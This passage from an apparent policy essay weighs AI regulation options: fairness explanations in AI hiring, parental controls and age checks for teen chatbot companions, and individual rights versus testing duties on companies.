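Explanations don't reliably help the person making the decision, either. The professionals who used the generic AI could see gender listed among the reasons for a grade, but the AI still swayed them. A rejected woman's lawyer could have used the same table as strong evidence of discrimination. However, a real employer would be unlikely to give her such a table, because its program would probably use proxies for gender.

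An explanation's content may matter more than whether one is given. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people made fairer parole decisions when given explanations specifically about fairness. A charter could therefore require the supermarket to tell its managers how the program's scores differ between men and women, as well as why it scored one applicant low.

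### Parental consent and controls

Florida's charter relied heavily on parents, and experience with social media suggests that few parents use optional controls. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the U.S. Senate in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. About 400,000 of them, or 2 per cent, had linked their accounts to a parent's through Snapchat's parental controls. Florida's bill would have involved a larger share of parents because it required their consent for companion accounts, but a parent who consents may never use the controls again.

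Children also get around age checks. In 2022 the British regulator Ofcom found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account that listed them as adults. If the 15-year-old in Tampa had such an account, the platform would not seek consent or send alerts. Predicting ages from behaviour, as OpenAI now does, should catch some of these users, though it will also misclassify some adults as children.

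Stricter checks can drive users elsewhere. Lang and colleagues (2025) studied American states that required pornography sites to verify ages. Searches fell by about half for the largest site that complied and rose by almost half for the largest site that did not. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter. Teenagers shut out of a well-known companion app might move to an obscure one with no crisis protocol. They might instead move to a general-purpose assistant, which would probably be an improvement, because those did much better than companion apps in the Singapore team's tests.

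The controls can endanger a child. Most parents would use the transcripts and self-harm alerts in Florida's bill to help. But about three-quarters of the people whom American child protection agencies identify as having abused or neglected a child are the child's parents. If a girl told a chatbot that her father hits her and that she wants to die, her father would get an alert and could then read what she had said about him. The bill had no exception for this case.

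OpenAI's parental controls carry less of this risk. A parent can set limits and may get an alert when the company detects signs of acute distress, but cannot read the teenager's chats. With these controls, the father in Tampa would learn less about the chatbot boyfriend, and a teenager with a violent parent would be safer. A legislature could also let a platform send the alert to a crisis service when the conversation suggests abuse at home. No study appears to have measured how often such alerts prevent or cause harm, so the choice between the two designs rests on judgement. The risk of exposure is greater for teenagers who have more reason to keep secrets, which is an argument for giving parents of 16- and 17-year-olds alerts and time limits but not transcripts.

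### Rights for individuals or duties for companies

Critics of AI bills of rights argue that individual rights leave enforcement to the person who was harmed. She has to read the notice, suspect a problem, ask for an explanation and file an appeal, and she may not know that anything went wrong.

Discrimination is the clearest case. In the made-up supermarket example, the program advanced 240 of 600 men and 120 of 400 women. At the men's rate, it would have advanced 160 women, so 40 women missed out, but nobody can tell which 40 of the 280 rejected women they were. Each of the 280 could receive an honest explanation without learning about the gap, which appears only when somebody counts everyone. Appeals would not close the gap either. If 11.5 per cent of the rejected women appealed, which is the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, the supermarket would hear from 32 women, who might not be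 among the 40 who missed out.

Defenders reply that rights create complaints, evidence and bargaining power, which help people who never use the rights. The data support this where people can see the harm. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that were appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, so people can learn to use a right. In Illinois, a few plaintiffs with a right to sue won money for more than a million Facebook users. Disclosure can also turn the public against a practice. In the UK experiment, people who learned about the chatbot's hidden aim supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, but the plain AI label had no such effect.

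The reply is much weaker for hidden harms. The two complaints reported under New York City's hiring law were too few to reveal a pattern or deter an employer. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, argue that more transparency could help applicants act against discrimination. That is plausible if companies disclose figures for whole groups, but a notice that a company uses AI gives an applicant little to act on.

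A duty on the company can protect people who take no action themselves. A ban on selling chat logs protects a user who has never heard of it, and a test before release can find a disparity that no applicant could see. The European experiment allows a rare direct comparison between human oversight and changing the AI beforehand. Human oversight of the generic AI did not prevent discrimination, even with a warning and explanations, while removing gender and nationality from the AI beforehand eliminated the gender bias in the professionals' choices.

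The fix lowered the fair AI's accuracy in the hiring task from 91 to 85 per cent, and it did not remove bias by nationality, which the professionals already had. Removing gender also worked partly because the programs used only a handful of details about each applicant. With a full CV, a program could infer gender from a women's football team or a career break. A duty to test a program's results is therefore better than a duty to delete a column of data. Wilson and Caliskan call for more impact assessments in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025), after seeing how readily people adopt a program's bias.

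One weakness of duties on companies is that they depend on somebody checking compliance. New York City's bias audits probably protected few applicants for that reason. Where a regulator is inactive, individuals can help enforce these duties if the law lets them sue. No field study shows that a legal duty to test AI before release has reduced harm, so the case for such duties rests on experiments and on reasoning about group data.

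The two approaches fit different harms. An individual right suits a wrong fact in a file or a refused treatment, since the person affected knows the most about it and has a reason to pursue it. A duty to test suits bias and dangerous design, which show up only across many users. Some harms need a third arrangement, in which a legislature could let a union or a civil rights group demand a hiring tool's results by sex and race and complain on behalf of everyone the tool rejected. The cashier would only need to tell such a group that the supermarket had turned her down, and the group could check the results for bias. European data protection law already lets non-profit bodies complain for individuals who ask them to.
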